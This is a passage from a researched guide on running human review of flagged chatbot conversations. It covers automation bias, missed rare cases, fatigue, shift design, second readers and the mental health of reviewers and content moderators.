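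Gaggle's spokeswoman said the contractors did only a first pass and forwarded anything doubtful. Twelve seconds per item may be enough to dismiss spam or an essay on *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which former reviewers said the software regularly flagged. But they also described reading long chat logs. One reviewer was relieved to see harmless items because they raised his hourly count, which let him spend longer on students who might need help. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that some people need more time to decide and may not be right for the job.

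Former employees who talk to a journalist may be unhappier than most, but records from Lawrence, Kansas, also suggest that the checks were weak. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle sent to the school district in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says "trained safety professionals" remove false positives before it alerts a school, so these alerts had apparently passed human review.

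A precision of just over a third is not terrible when real danger is rare, and officials said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats. But false alarms triggered by homework should be among the easiest to recognise. The records can't show how many students in danger Gaggle missed.

False alarms matter more when the people who receive them act quickly. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Lurye doesn't say how many of the hospitalised students were in danger.

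### Automation bias and the Allegheny hotline

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a reviewer might read the three messages that a classifier highlighted and miss a worse one further down. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, a reviewer might report a user to the police over a flagged message even though the rest of the conversation shows that the user is writing a novel.

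Earlier research they review found that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too heavily on a machine, while having to answer to others for a decision makes them rely on it less. People can also rely too little on a machine. Those who have seen an algorithm make mistakes sometimes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A reviewer could easily develop this aversion when 92% of the flags they see are false.

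De-Arteaga and her colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave staff a tool that displayed a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the county discovered it only later. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions in 11,802 cases.

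Staff used the tool. They investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, compared with 58% of similar cases before they had the tool. But they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases with the label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because the county opened a case for more than half of the underrated families it investigated, compared with 15% of the other families with similar displayed scores.

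The result is encouraging, but staff still followed a wrong mandatory label more often than not. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since "wrong" means only that the tool should have displayed something else. Many of the score errors were also small.

The researchers think it helped that staff could hear the original allegation, look up the family's records and take time over both. Staff had also made these decisions for years without a score. The researchers couldn't vary any of these conditions, so they can't say which mattered most. An AI company's reviewers can read the original conversation, but most will never have worked without a classifier. They should therefore practise without scores during training and keep judging a sample of live cases without them.

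### When human review gives false reassurance

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that this can make matters worse. If people can't reliably correct the algorithm, the requirement gives false reassurance without preventing harm. Agencies can then adopt flawed systems and avoid responsibility for the results.

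Gaggle's answer to American lawmakers fits this argument well. According to Keierleber, the company said it relied on a "highly trained content review team" and described two tiers of review, but did not disclose that low-paid contractors made up the first tier. That answer would have given readers more confidence in the alerts than a 12-second check justified.

The Allegheny study partly answers Green, because it found that people corrected a faulty algorithm in real cases. But those people had time, experience and independent information, which a policy that only requires "human review" doesn't guarantee. An AI company shouldn't cite its reviewers as a safeguard until it has measured how often they reverse wrong flags. It should also measure how often they dismiss correct ones, because a careless reviewer can make a good classifier less useful.

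### Why people miss rare cases

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

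Experts also miss more targets when few are present. In a study described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images were part of their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Rare kinds of target are particularly easy to miss. In a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

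These studies used images, so the numbers may not carry over to reading conversations. But if the effect applies to reviewers at all, it changes the earlier staffing estimates, which assumed that reviewers recognise 80% of serious cases however many harmless ones are in the queue. Without a second filter, only 8% of the cases in the queue are serious. If reviewers recognised fewer than 72% of these, they would catch fewer serious cases than with the strict filter, despite reading six times as many conversations.

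The effect could also distort the company's checks on the filter. Only about 1% of the flags that the filter discards are serious. Reviewers who read a random sample of the discarded flags would find 54 mistakes a month if they recognised every one. If they missed 30%, they would find only about 38, and the company would think its filter was safer than it was.

Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly or search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

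In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success by scattering extra targets through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also saw 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and learned where it was immediately after each answer. The extra displays helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students and two target letters, extra displays raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%.

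However, the benefit was narrow. When 67 students searched for both T and O but the extra displays contained only one of these letters, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that the extra displays drew their eyes towards shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often, rather than making them search more thoroughly.

A company could apply this by hiding test cases in the queue and telling reviewers the correct answer right after they decide. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software adds a fake gun or explosive to an X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Becker's results suggest the test cases should include every important kind of danger. Reviewers who are tested only on suicide cases may get no better at noticing a user who plans to poison a relative.

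Lapses of attention also seem to matter. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that in some tasks people also fall into a habit of answering "nothing there" and respond too quickly. Another experiment found that people can catch these slips if they can correct their last answer. A review screen should therefore make it easy to reopen a case the reviewer has just dismissed.

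### Alert fatigue

The best-known example of alert fatigue comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, high doses and drug interactions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, since a warning about a combination the patient has taken safely for years isn't much use. But a doctor who has dismissed 50 useless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it.

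The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use* reports a similar problem in the Lawrence school district, where the older filter had produced 546,572 keyword detections since Gaggle's launch, most of them false. Gaggle was more accurate, but it still sent staff so many alerts that a district leader apologised to them.

Reviewers can skim a flag, though they can't ignore it as easily as a doctor can close a pop-up window. Faster reading doesn't prove fatigue, because reviewers who have seen a hundred school essays about a massacre get quicker at recognising them. To tell fatigue from practice, the company should have someone else read a sample of the fast dismissals and check whether more of them are wrong.

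The best remedy is to send reviewers fewer useless flags. The company can count how often reviewers act on each type of flag and ask engineers to fix the types they rarely act on. Lawrence officials adjusted Gaggle's settings after the software mistook a photography class's work for nudity. But a type of flag that is right only once in 500 times may be the only warning of a rare danger. The company could keep that type and require a second sign of trouble before sending the case to a person. Grouping each user's flags into one case would also reduce interruptions.

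### Do tired people make worse decisions?

Nurses on medical phone lines, like reviewers, judge how urgent a stranger's problem is, then move straight to the next. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019) analysed 3,948 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's NHS 24 helpline, following each nurse for two shifts, and counted a decision as cautious if the nurse directed the caller to another health professional within 12 hours.

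The estimated chance of a cautious decision rose from 75.4% immediately after a break to 82.0% by the last call before the next one, a little over two hours later on average. The total time a nurse had been at work made no difference. The researchers allowed for the hour of the day, but they didn't know what callers had said, so they couldn't tell whether the more cautious decisions were worse.

In the Swedish study *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and methods before receiving the data. They expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent and to fall back on their usual rating for each kind of complaint. They obtained records of 231,076 calls involving 174 nurses, but their main tests used only a small part of these.

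One test used 9,648 calls from weekday afternoons, when nurses finishing a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived. The first group had worked for about six and a half hours on average and the second for just over half an hour. Callers reached them more or less at random, yet the two groups gave almost the same urgency ratings. Another test compared 3,794 calls before and after breaks. Ratings were slightly lower before a break, although the researchers had predicted they would be higher. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

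The Swedish data also show how easily a company could mistake a change in cases for reviewer fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Fatigue may explain the difference, but people who call at midnight may also be sicker, and their local clinics are closed. Reviewers may likewise escalate more cases at night because more users are in danger then. To measure fatigue, a company should compare reviewers who are reading from the same queue at the same time but started work at different hours.

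In both studies, total time at work made little or no difference. Their findings on breaks differ, and the Swedish study is more convincing because its researchers had less freedom to choose an analysis that suited them. However, it may have tested shorter stretches of work, since its calls lasted about half as long as the Scottish ones and nurses needed to take only five in a row to qualify. Neither study measured whether the decisions were right.

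If tired people do prefer the easiest option, the screen's design partly determines which option that is. The nurses could hand a difficult caller to someone else, and a tired reviewer might pass more cases to the next tier for the same reason. But if escalating a case requires a long form and dismissing it takes one click, a tired reviewer may dismiss more. Escalating and dismissing a case should take about the same effort.

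### Breaks, night shifts and quotas

Regular breaks make sense regardless of the Scottish result, because they are cheap, reviewers read more upsetting material than most nurses hear, and people whose minds have started to wander probably need to stop for a while. But a company shouldn't assume that breaks will make its reviewers more accurate. The legal minimum in the UK is low. Staff who work more than six hours are entitled to one 20-minute break, according to *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care*.

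We can't tell from either nurse study whether people judge cases worse at 4 a.m. The clearest Swedish comparison covered only afternoons, and the researchers warn that sleepiness may have affected some of the night calls around breaks. A company can avoid night shifts by employing a second team in another time zone. A company that uses night shifts should give the same test cases to day and night reviewers. If the night team recognises fewer of the serious cases, the company should move the difficult decisions to daytime staff elsewhere.

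The evidence against quotas is indirect but fairly persuasive. Time pressure can increase automation bias, and the Gaggle reviewer who welcomed harmless items was rationing his attention to meet a target. Gaggle isn't unusual in setting targets. A moderator who checked abuse reports for the dating app Bumble, some of them flagged by software, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) that he had to clear 100 an hour.

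Even a generous quota gives reviewers the strongest reason to rush when the most users are in danger, because serious cases take longer to review. Suppose a reviewer must finish ten cases an hour, and a serious case takes 18 minutes. An hour with one serious case leaves 42 minutes for the other nine, which is tight but possible. An hour with three leaves six minutes for the other seven.

Managers need to know how quickly the queue is moving, but they can set a target for how long urgent cases wait and make the whole team responsible for it. If one reviewer is much faster or slower than colleagues on similar cases, a supervisor should read some of that person's decisions before drawing any conclusion, because the slowest reviewer may be the only one who reads each case to the end.

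### What the reviewer sees, and when

When a reviewer opens a case, the screen should show the flagged message within the conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and list any earlier flags on the account, because the message alone can mislead. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose classmates had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Read alone, that sentence could look like a threat with a target and a day. Her mother said the rest of the chat showed that it was an offensive joke.

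Reviewers shouldn't see a user's whole history by default, but they should be able to open older conversations when they have a reason, and the system should record that reason. For example, they might want to know whether a user who mentions "last time" has described an earlier suicide attempt.

The screen should hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. Otherwise a high score may influence how the reviewer reads an ambiguous message, and a low one may discourage further reading. The Allegheny staff could see the score from the start, so their results don't show whether hiding it works better. Hiding the score is only a partial solution, because reviewers know that a classifier flagged every case and can guess that those at the top of a priority queue scored highly. If software detects a possible attempt in progress, the screen should show this immediately.

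The reviewer should see the score after making a first judgement, because it may contain useful information. When Allegheny County introduced its tool, the share of investigations in which the county opened a new case rose from 18% to 21%. A reviewer who changes a decision after seeing the score should give a reason, and the company should keep both decisions. If reviewers change their minds on 100 test cases, 70 times from wrong to right and 30 times from right to wrong, the score is helping overall, but the company should look closely at the 30. If the numbers were reversed, the company should stop displaying the score.

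Reviewers need to be more cautious with summaries written by a language model than with scores. The woman in the previous section asked how to leave her dog to a neighbour and later mentioned that she still had the tablets from last time. "The user wants help with a letter about her pet" would accurately summarise most of that conversation, but a reviewer who relied on it would dismiss the case. A model might also describe a sarcastic remark as a threat.

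De-Arteaga and colleagues considered a similar risk in Allegheny. If the tool had displayed the information behind each score, staff might have noticed the fault sooner, but they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records. A summary should therefore appear only after the reviewer's first judgement, and each statement in it should link to the message that supports it. A reviewer should never close a case on the summary alone. The company can test whether reviewers follow this rule by including unmarked test cases in which the summary leaves out the most important message.

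Hidden test cases take up reviewers' time. In the strict-filter example, a first-tier reviewer reads about 30 cases a shift. Adding three serious test cases every two shifts, at 18 minutes each, would use about 8% of the reviewer's reading time, so the company would need about nine more people in that tier. Each reviewer would take more than three months to see 100 of these test cases, so managers shouldn't judge anyone on one bad week's results. The system must also reveal that a case is a test before anyone phones a relative or the police.

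Nearly half of the cases in that queue are already serious, so hidden cases would probably be more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving their attention. Hidden cases could improve detection more in the sample of discarded flags, where serious cases are rare.

### When to use a second reader

Before the company reports someone to the police or sends help without consent, a second qualified person should read the conversation. That person shouldn't see the first reader's decision or notes, because a colleague's opinion can influence a reader just as a machine's score can. When a user may already be dying, the company shouldn't wait for a second reading to call for help.

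In the sample staffing plan, the third tier handles 40 cases a day at 90 minutes each. If half of those cases needed a second full reading, the company would have to add about nine people to that tier.

A second reading of these cases can prevent an unnecessary police visit, but it doesn't help a user whose case the first tier has already dismissed. In the strict-filter example, the first tier dismisses about 1,112 cases a day, 162 of them serious. Rereading every dismissal would take about 38 more staff. Assuming the dismissed serious cases are harder than average and these staff recognise only half of them, they would catch 81 more a day. Rereading would catch more serious cases with fewer added staff than switching to the gentler filter, which required 62 more staff and caught 58 more serious cases. A company that can't afford 38 more people could start by rereading the dismissals that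 took the least time.

Research on second readers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which working in pairs reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers into a simulated screening task didn't improve sensitivity over having a second reader. This suggests that hidden test cases are not a substitute for a second reader, at least in image review. Two reviewers who took the same course may also make the same mistake, so it would help to pair people from different backgrounds, such as a crisis-line counsellor and an investigator.

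### A sample shift

In this eight-hour shift, each first-tier reviewer reads for 5.5 hours, the figure used in the staffing estimates, and never for more than 75 minutes at a time.

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9.00–9.20 | Take over open cases from the previous site |
| 9.20–10.35 | Read cases |
| 10.35–10.50 | Break |
| 10.50–12.05 | Read cases |
| 12.05–12.45 | Lunch |
| 12.45–14.00 | Read cases |
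| 14.00–14.15 | Break |
| 14.15–15.15 | Read cases |
| 15.15–15.30 | Break |
| 15.30–16.15 | Read cases |
| 16.15–17.00 | Discuss difficult cases with a supervisor and hand over any that are still open |

The 75-minute limit is a judgement, since no study has established how long someone can read such conversations before making more mistakes. The blocks get shorter later in the day as a precaution, although the nurse studies give little reason to think that total time at work matters. Reviewers should stagger their breaks so that urgent cases don't wait, and a colleague should take over an unfinished case if its reviewer needs to stop.

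A company could improve on this timetable by randomly assigning some reviewers to 45-minute blocks and others to 75-minute blocks for a few months, with the same total reading time. If reviewers working in shorter blocks recognise more of the hidden test cases, everyone should switch to shorter blocks. If there is no difference, reviewers could choose the pattern they prefer.

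## Protecting reviewers from secondary trauma

On the sample shift in the previous section, a first-tier reviewer reads about 30 cases a day, nearly half of them serious. Over a year, that is roughly 3,000 conversations involving people who may be about to kill themselves or attack someone. No published study has measured how reviewing chatbot conversations affects reviewers, so companies have to rely on studies of similar but not identical jobs, such as those of social media moderators, crisis-line workers and others who deal with strangers' suffering.

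### Four kinds of harm

| Condition | What it is | Signs in a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress | Trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering | A user's words come back at home; the reviewer sleeps badly or keeps checking on relatives |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | A psychiatric diagnosis that requires lasting symptoms which disrupt someone's life | Unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders, guilt or fear, and constant alertness, for more than a month |
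| Burnout | Exhaustion from prolonged demands at work | Dread before shifts, cynicism about users, a feeling that the work achieves nothing |
| Moral distress | The strain of believing an action is right and being unable to take it | Anger or guilt about a case that someone senior closed |

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) explains that secondary traumatic stress shares symptoms with PTSD, such as intrusive thoughts. Some researchers use the term vicarious trauma for a lasting change in how people see themselves and the world, such as a growing belief that nobody can be trusted.

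DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, does not normally count events seen on a screen as a cause of PTSD. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) points out that it makes an exception for people who repeatedly see disturbing details as part of their job. The exception would probably cover a user's detailed account of a rape but not a hundred vague messages about wanting to disappear, which could still wear a reviewer out.

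A company needs to know which problem its reviewers have, because the remedies differ. Therapy can treat PTSD, but it can't shorten the queue that is burning someone out. Reviewers with moral distress, a concept from nursing, need a way to challenge decisions. Some of the OpenAI employees who reportedly wanted to tell the police about Van Rootselaar may have felt moral distress after the shooting, and wellness benefits such as yoga classes would have done little to relieve it.

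### How common distress is among moderators

In *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) found no scientific study that had counted how many moderators had PTSD, and warned that journalists' interviews might over-represent people with symptoms. The warning was fair, although two of the authors worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that supplies moderators.

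*The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 11 moderators who had seen child sexual abuse material. Some had intrusive images when they were near children or during sex. Some avoided children or had become more suspicious of other adults.

Ruth Spence and colleagues ran an open online survey for *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024). Spence and DeMarco repeated much of it inside one company for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025). Both surveys used the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about anxiety, low mood and other problems in the past week. For *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues gave the CORE-10 to current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok.

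| Study | Who took part | How researchers found them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188 moderators who completed the CORE-10 | Social media posts and professional networks | 34.6% had moderate to severe distress |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | The company passed on the survey | 24.4% had moderate to severe distress |
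| Gauthier and colleagues, international sample | 166 moderators | Emails to contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD, and 48.5% above the one for depression |
| Gauthier and colleagues, US sample | 19 moderators and 26 technology support workers | Emails, online posts and flyers | Five moderators had probable PTSD by questionnaire, one by clinical interview |
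| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 moderators | Flyers in moderators' online groups | 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress |

The survey inside one company is the best guide to an ordinary workforce, because four in five of its moderators answered. The open survey recruited through social media, where people who feel damaged by their work have more reason to respond, and this may partly explain why it found more distress. But the company's moderators had a fairly mild job. Only 29% of them saw something distressing every day, so their results shouldn't reassure a company whose reviewers see such material every hour.

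The African results are far worse, and the percentages understate the gap because the 55% includes only people who scored 20 or more on the CORE-10, while the "moderate to severe" band in the other two surveys seems to start at 15. The average score was 21.9 in the African sample and 10.7 at the single company. The flyers may have attracted the most distressed moderators, but that effect would have to be very strong to explain the difference. Many moderators described expired work permits, low pay and secrecy agreements, so the survey can't show how much of the distress came from the content.

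Gauthier's American sample shows that questionnaires can overestimate how common PTSD is. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the cut-off, but trained interviewers diagnosed only one with PTSD. Of the technology support workers, 15% also scored above the cut-off, although they didn't expect to see anything disturbing at work. One in 19 is about 5%, but with so few people the true rate could be from under 1% to about 26%. The interviewers also found a current mood disorder in three of the moderators and none of the support workers, so a company should look for depression as carefully as for PTSD.

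None of these studies assessed people before they became moderators, so some may have been unwell already.

### The Kenyan diagnoses and the Facebook settlement

In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports with a labour court in Nairobi. The moderators were suing Meta and its contractor Samasource, now called Sama. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reported that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD and other conditions. The other conditions included generalised anxiety disorder and major depression, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*.

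A psychiatrist's diagnosis is stronger evidence than a questionnaire score, but these figures can't show how common PTSD is among moderators. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reports 185 claimants, and nearly everyone Kanyanya examined seems to have received a diagnosis. A diagnosis could also help the claimants' case, and The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reports that the migrant moderators among them wanted 140 million shillings each. But the case also concerned dismissals and working conditions, so people didn't have to be ill to join it, which makes selection alone a less likely explanation for such a high rate.

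The claimants had also lost their jobs, which some had moved to Kenya to take. These experiences could have caused or worsened depression and anxiety, but they are a less likely explanation for intrusive memories of murders and child abuse.

Facebook had already settled a similar case in the United States, agreeing in 2020 to pay $52 million (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026, *No Evidence of Protection*). The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators, whether or not they had fallen ill. Each was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could receive more. Facebook also agreed to improve access to counselling and give moderators more control over how they viewed disturbing material. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the work had caused anyone's illness.

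A Spanish court has since ruled that one moderator's mental health condition was due to work, according to Spence and DeMarco. In Kenya, Meta argued that the labour court had no power over a foreign company that didn't employ the moderators, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could proceed. An AI company therefore shouldn't assume that hiring reviewers through a contractor abroad will protect it from their claims.

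### Crisis-line workers, and what may differ for chat reviewers

Crisis-line workers spend their shifts on conversations much like the ones reviewers read. In a 2018 review in the journal *Crisis*, Taneile Kitchingman and colleagues found preliminary evidence that telephone crisis workers experience vicarious trauma, stress and burnout. Distressed workers may also respond less well to callers. The studies they reviewed were too few and too weak to show how common these problems were. Emergency dispatchers do comparable work, and Steiger and colleagues cite research in which many dispatchers had felt acute distress during or just after at least one call.

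Reviewers see fewer graphic images than social media moderators, which might protect them. But text can be upsetting too. In *Awe versus aww* (2022), more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text-only posts, and those who had moderated for longer reacted more negatively. Reviewers may also picture what they read. In Gauthier's international sample, among moderators who had experienced a trauma, those who tended to think in vivid mental images had more severe PTSD symptoms.

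A moderator may look at a post for seconds, but a reviewer may spend 20 minutes reading about one person's marriage, debts and plans for a funeral, and can easily become attached to them. Empathy should help a reviewer notice danger, but it may also harm the reviewer. In Gauthier's small American sample, more empathetic people had more symptoms of depression.

Reviewers usually hear nothing more after a case closes, whereas a crisis-line counsellor may at least hear a caller become calmer. Moderators in the open survey who received feedback about how their work helped users were less distressed, so hearing nothing probably makes reviewing harder, though it might occasionally spare reviewers terrible news.

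Reviewers have more power to act than most moderators, because they can trigger an alert to a relative or a call to the police. This could make the job more rewarding, or leave them blaming themselves for a mistake. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) describes three experiments in which making decisions about images didn't increase the harm of viewing them. The result may not apply to reviewers, because deciding whether a picture breaks a rule is much easier to forget than deciding whether to send someone an ambulance.

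### Screening applicants and describing the job honestly

Some companies test applicants for resilience. TaskUs screens every moderator it hires, and *The cognitive adaptability and resiliency employment screener (CARES)* describes the development of one such test. It has 67 questions about matters such as managing stress. Its developers found it reliable in large samples from the Philippines, meaning that it measures something consistently, but they describe this as only the first few steps. An employer also needs to know whether people who fail the test would have become ill in the job.

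Screening could also exclude good reviewers. Someone who has survived a suicidal crisis may be quick to recognise one, and won't necessarily find the work harder than other people do. In the United States, disability law restricts medical questions before a job offer. There isn't enough evidence to justify rejecting people for a low resilience score.

An AI company should describe the reviewing job honestly to applicants. Some of the moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed had applied for jobs advertised as "customer service" or "translation" and learned what they involved only when training began. Others said the training material was much milder than the content they later moderated, and by then many had moved to another country. The company should let applicants read several realistic cases before they accept, pay them for that time, and let them withdraw without giving a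 reason. It should also let trainees move to another job if they find they can't do this one.

### Limits on exposure

Moderators who see disturbing material more often are usually more distressed. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, those who saw it daily scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 distress scale than those who saw it less than weekly or monthly, after allowing for age, sex and a few other differences. A similar pattern appeared in the open survey, but it disappeared when the researchers also took account of supportive colleagues, feedback and whether people felt bad about taking breaks. This could mean that good conditions protect people, or that distressed people see their colleagues and breaks more negatively.

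Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours of disturbing content and symptoms. But most of the moderators they studied spent about four hours a day or less on it, so the study provides little evidence about longer exposure. Nobody has established a safe number of hours. A limit of three hours a day, the average in the international sample, is a cautious starting point.

Rotation between tasks has even less direct evidence behind it, and there seems to be no trial of it among moderators. It can only reduce exposure if the other task is less distressing, so moving a reviewer from suicide cases to child abuse cases would not give them a rest. Customer support may not give them one either. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support at the company Spence and DeMarco studied said their wellbeing had improved, and the technology support workers in Gauthier's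 study had more problems with alcohol than the moderators. Better alternatives include writing test cases, updating guidance and checking conversations that are probably harmless.

### When software removes the easy cases

The second filter in the staffing estimates removes most false alarms before they reach a person, so reviewers spend more of their reading time on serious cases. At the reading times used earlier (18 minutes for a serious case and five for a harmless one), a reviewer who reads for 5.5 hours spends about 1.3 hours on serious cases without the filter, 2.8 hours with the gentle filter and 4.1 hours with the strict one.

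The strict filter barely reduces the distressing material that the team reads. The first tier's total falls from 270 hours a day to 243, and only because the filter wrongly discards some serious cases. Far fewer people share those hours, so each person's exposure triples. A company that looks only at the number of cases could mistake the filter for a wellbeing measure.

It would be better for the company to keep filtering out false alarms and spend part of the savings on extra reviewers. Reading harmless conversations isn't necessarily restful, since the reviewer has to stay alert for a serious one, and no study shows that mixing them in protects anyone. Limiting reviewers to an average of three hours of serious cases a shift would raise the first tier from 98 people to about 133. Applying the same limit to all three tiers would raise the total from 186 to about 285, because nearly everything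 the higher tiers read is serious.

That is expensive for a limit based on weak evidence, but the extra 99 people would have time for other work. Rereading dismissed cases and sampling discarded flags would take about 44 people anyway, although some of those conversations are serious and would count towards the limit. A company that can't afford the rest should start with the second tier, where more than nine cases in ten are serious, so reviewers get almost no relief.

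### Blurring, greyscale and other ways to soften the material

Social media companies let moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. The research that Steiger and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. Greyscale improved the mood of Google's moderators, but blurring irritated them. In another experiment, negative feelings were lowest when images were blurred, including when people could reveal them by moving the mouse. McDonough and colleagues cite newer research by members of their own team in which changing images in these ways didn't reduce harm. An AI company should still offer both tools for images that users upload, because some people like having control, but it shouldn't count them as protection.

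Text is harder to soften. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested software that alters hateful comments before moderators read them. Altering a suicidal message in this way could remove the evidence the reviewer needs. For example, if the software changed "I've taken all the tablets" to "I'm feeling very low", the reviewer could choose the wrong response.

McDonough and colleagues also tested whether it helps to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen, as some guides advise journalists and investigators to do. They had 202 people judge disturbing images and asked roughly half the participants to imagine the glass. Both groups had about the same number of intrusive thoughts afterwards, and their anxiety rose by similar amounts. The thoughts were less vivid in the group that imagined the glass, but the researchers still advise against recommending the technique. It is free, but a company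 might offer it in place of something that works.

Pleasant pictures during breaks did no better. In *Awe versus aww*, baby animals and beautiful landscapes failed to help experienced moderators.

### Support from colleagues and clinicians

The evidence for peer support comes mainly from surveys. Moderators with supportive colleagues were less distressed in the open survey, and those in Gauthier's international sample who had talked to more people about their job had fewer symptoms. But distressed people may withdraw from others, which would produce the same pattern. In a 2010 trial on Royal Navy warships, Neil Greenberg and colleagues found that training sailors to support one another after traumatic events did no harm but made little difference to their mental health. Peer support is inexpensive and most people seem to value it, so a company should provide time for it without expecting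 it to prevent illness.

Clinical supervision is a regular meeting in which a mental health professional discusses difficult cases with reviewers and asks how the work is affecting them. Therapists and many counsellors already have it. There seems to be no trial of it among moderators, but it has a clear advantage over a counselling service because nobody has to admit to a problem to attend. The clinical supervisor shouldn't assess anyone's performance, because reviewers would then have a reason to hide their symptoms.

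Resilience training has more data behind it, but the data can't settle whether it works. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators who took a programme run by TaskUs, the researchers' employer. Secondary traumatic stress stayed about the same, while burnout and resilience got slightly worse. Only 131 people remained at the last measurement, and there was no comparison group to show whether the moderators would have become much worse or stayed the same without the programme.

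Therapy is most useful for people who already have symptoms, and there are well-tested treatments for PTSD and depression. Moderators don't always trust the services their employers provide. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly lower. Those who worried about its confidentiality were much more distressed. The worry might cause distress, or distressed people might worry more because they have more to lose from a leak. News reports cited by Steiger and colleagues allege that some counsellors were pressured to reveal what moderators had told them.

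*When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on the mental health of people who test AI systems, says that some moderators avoid therapy because they fear traumatising the therapist. An AI company should therefore pay for outside therapists experienced in treating trauma, and receive bills that don't identify anyone.

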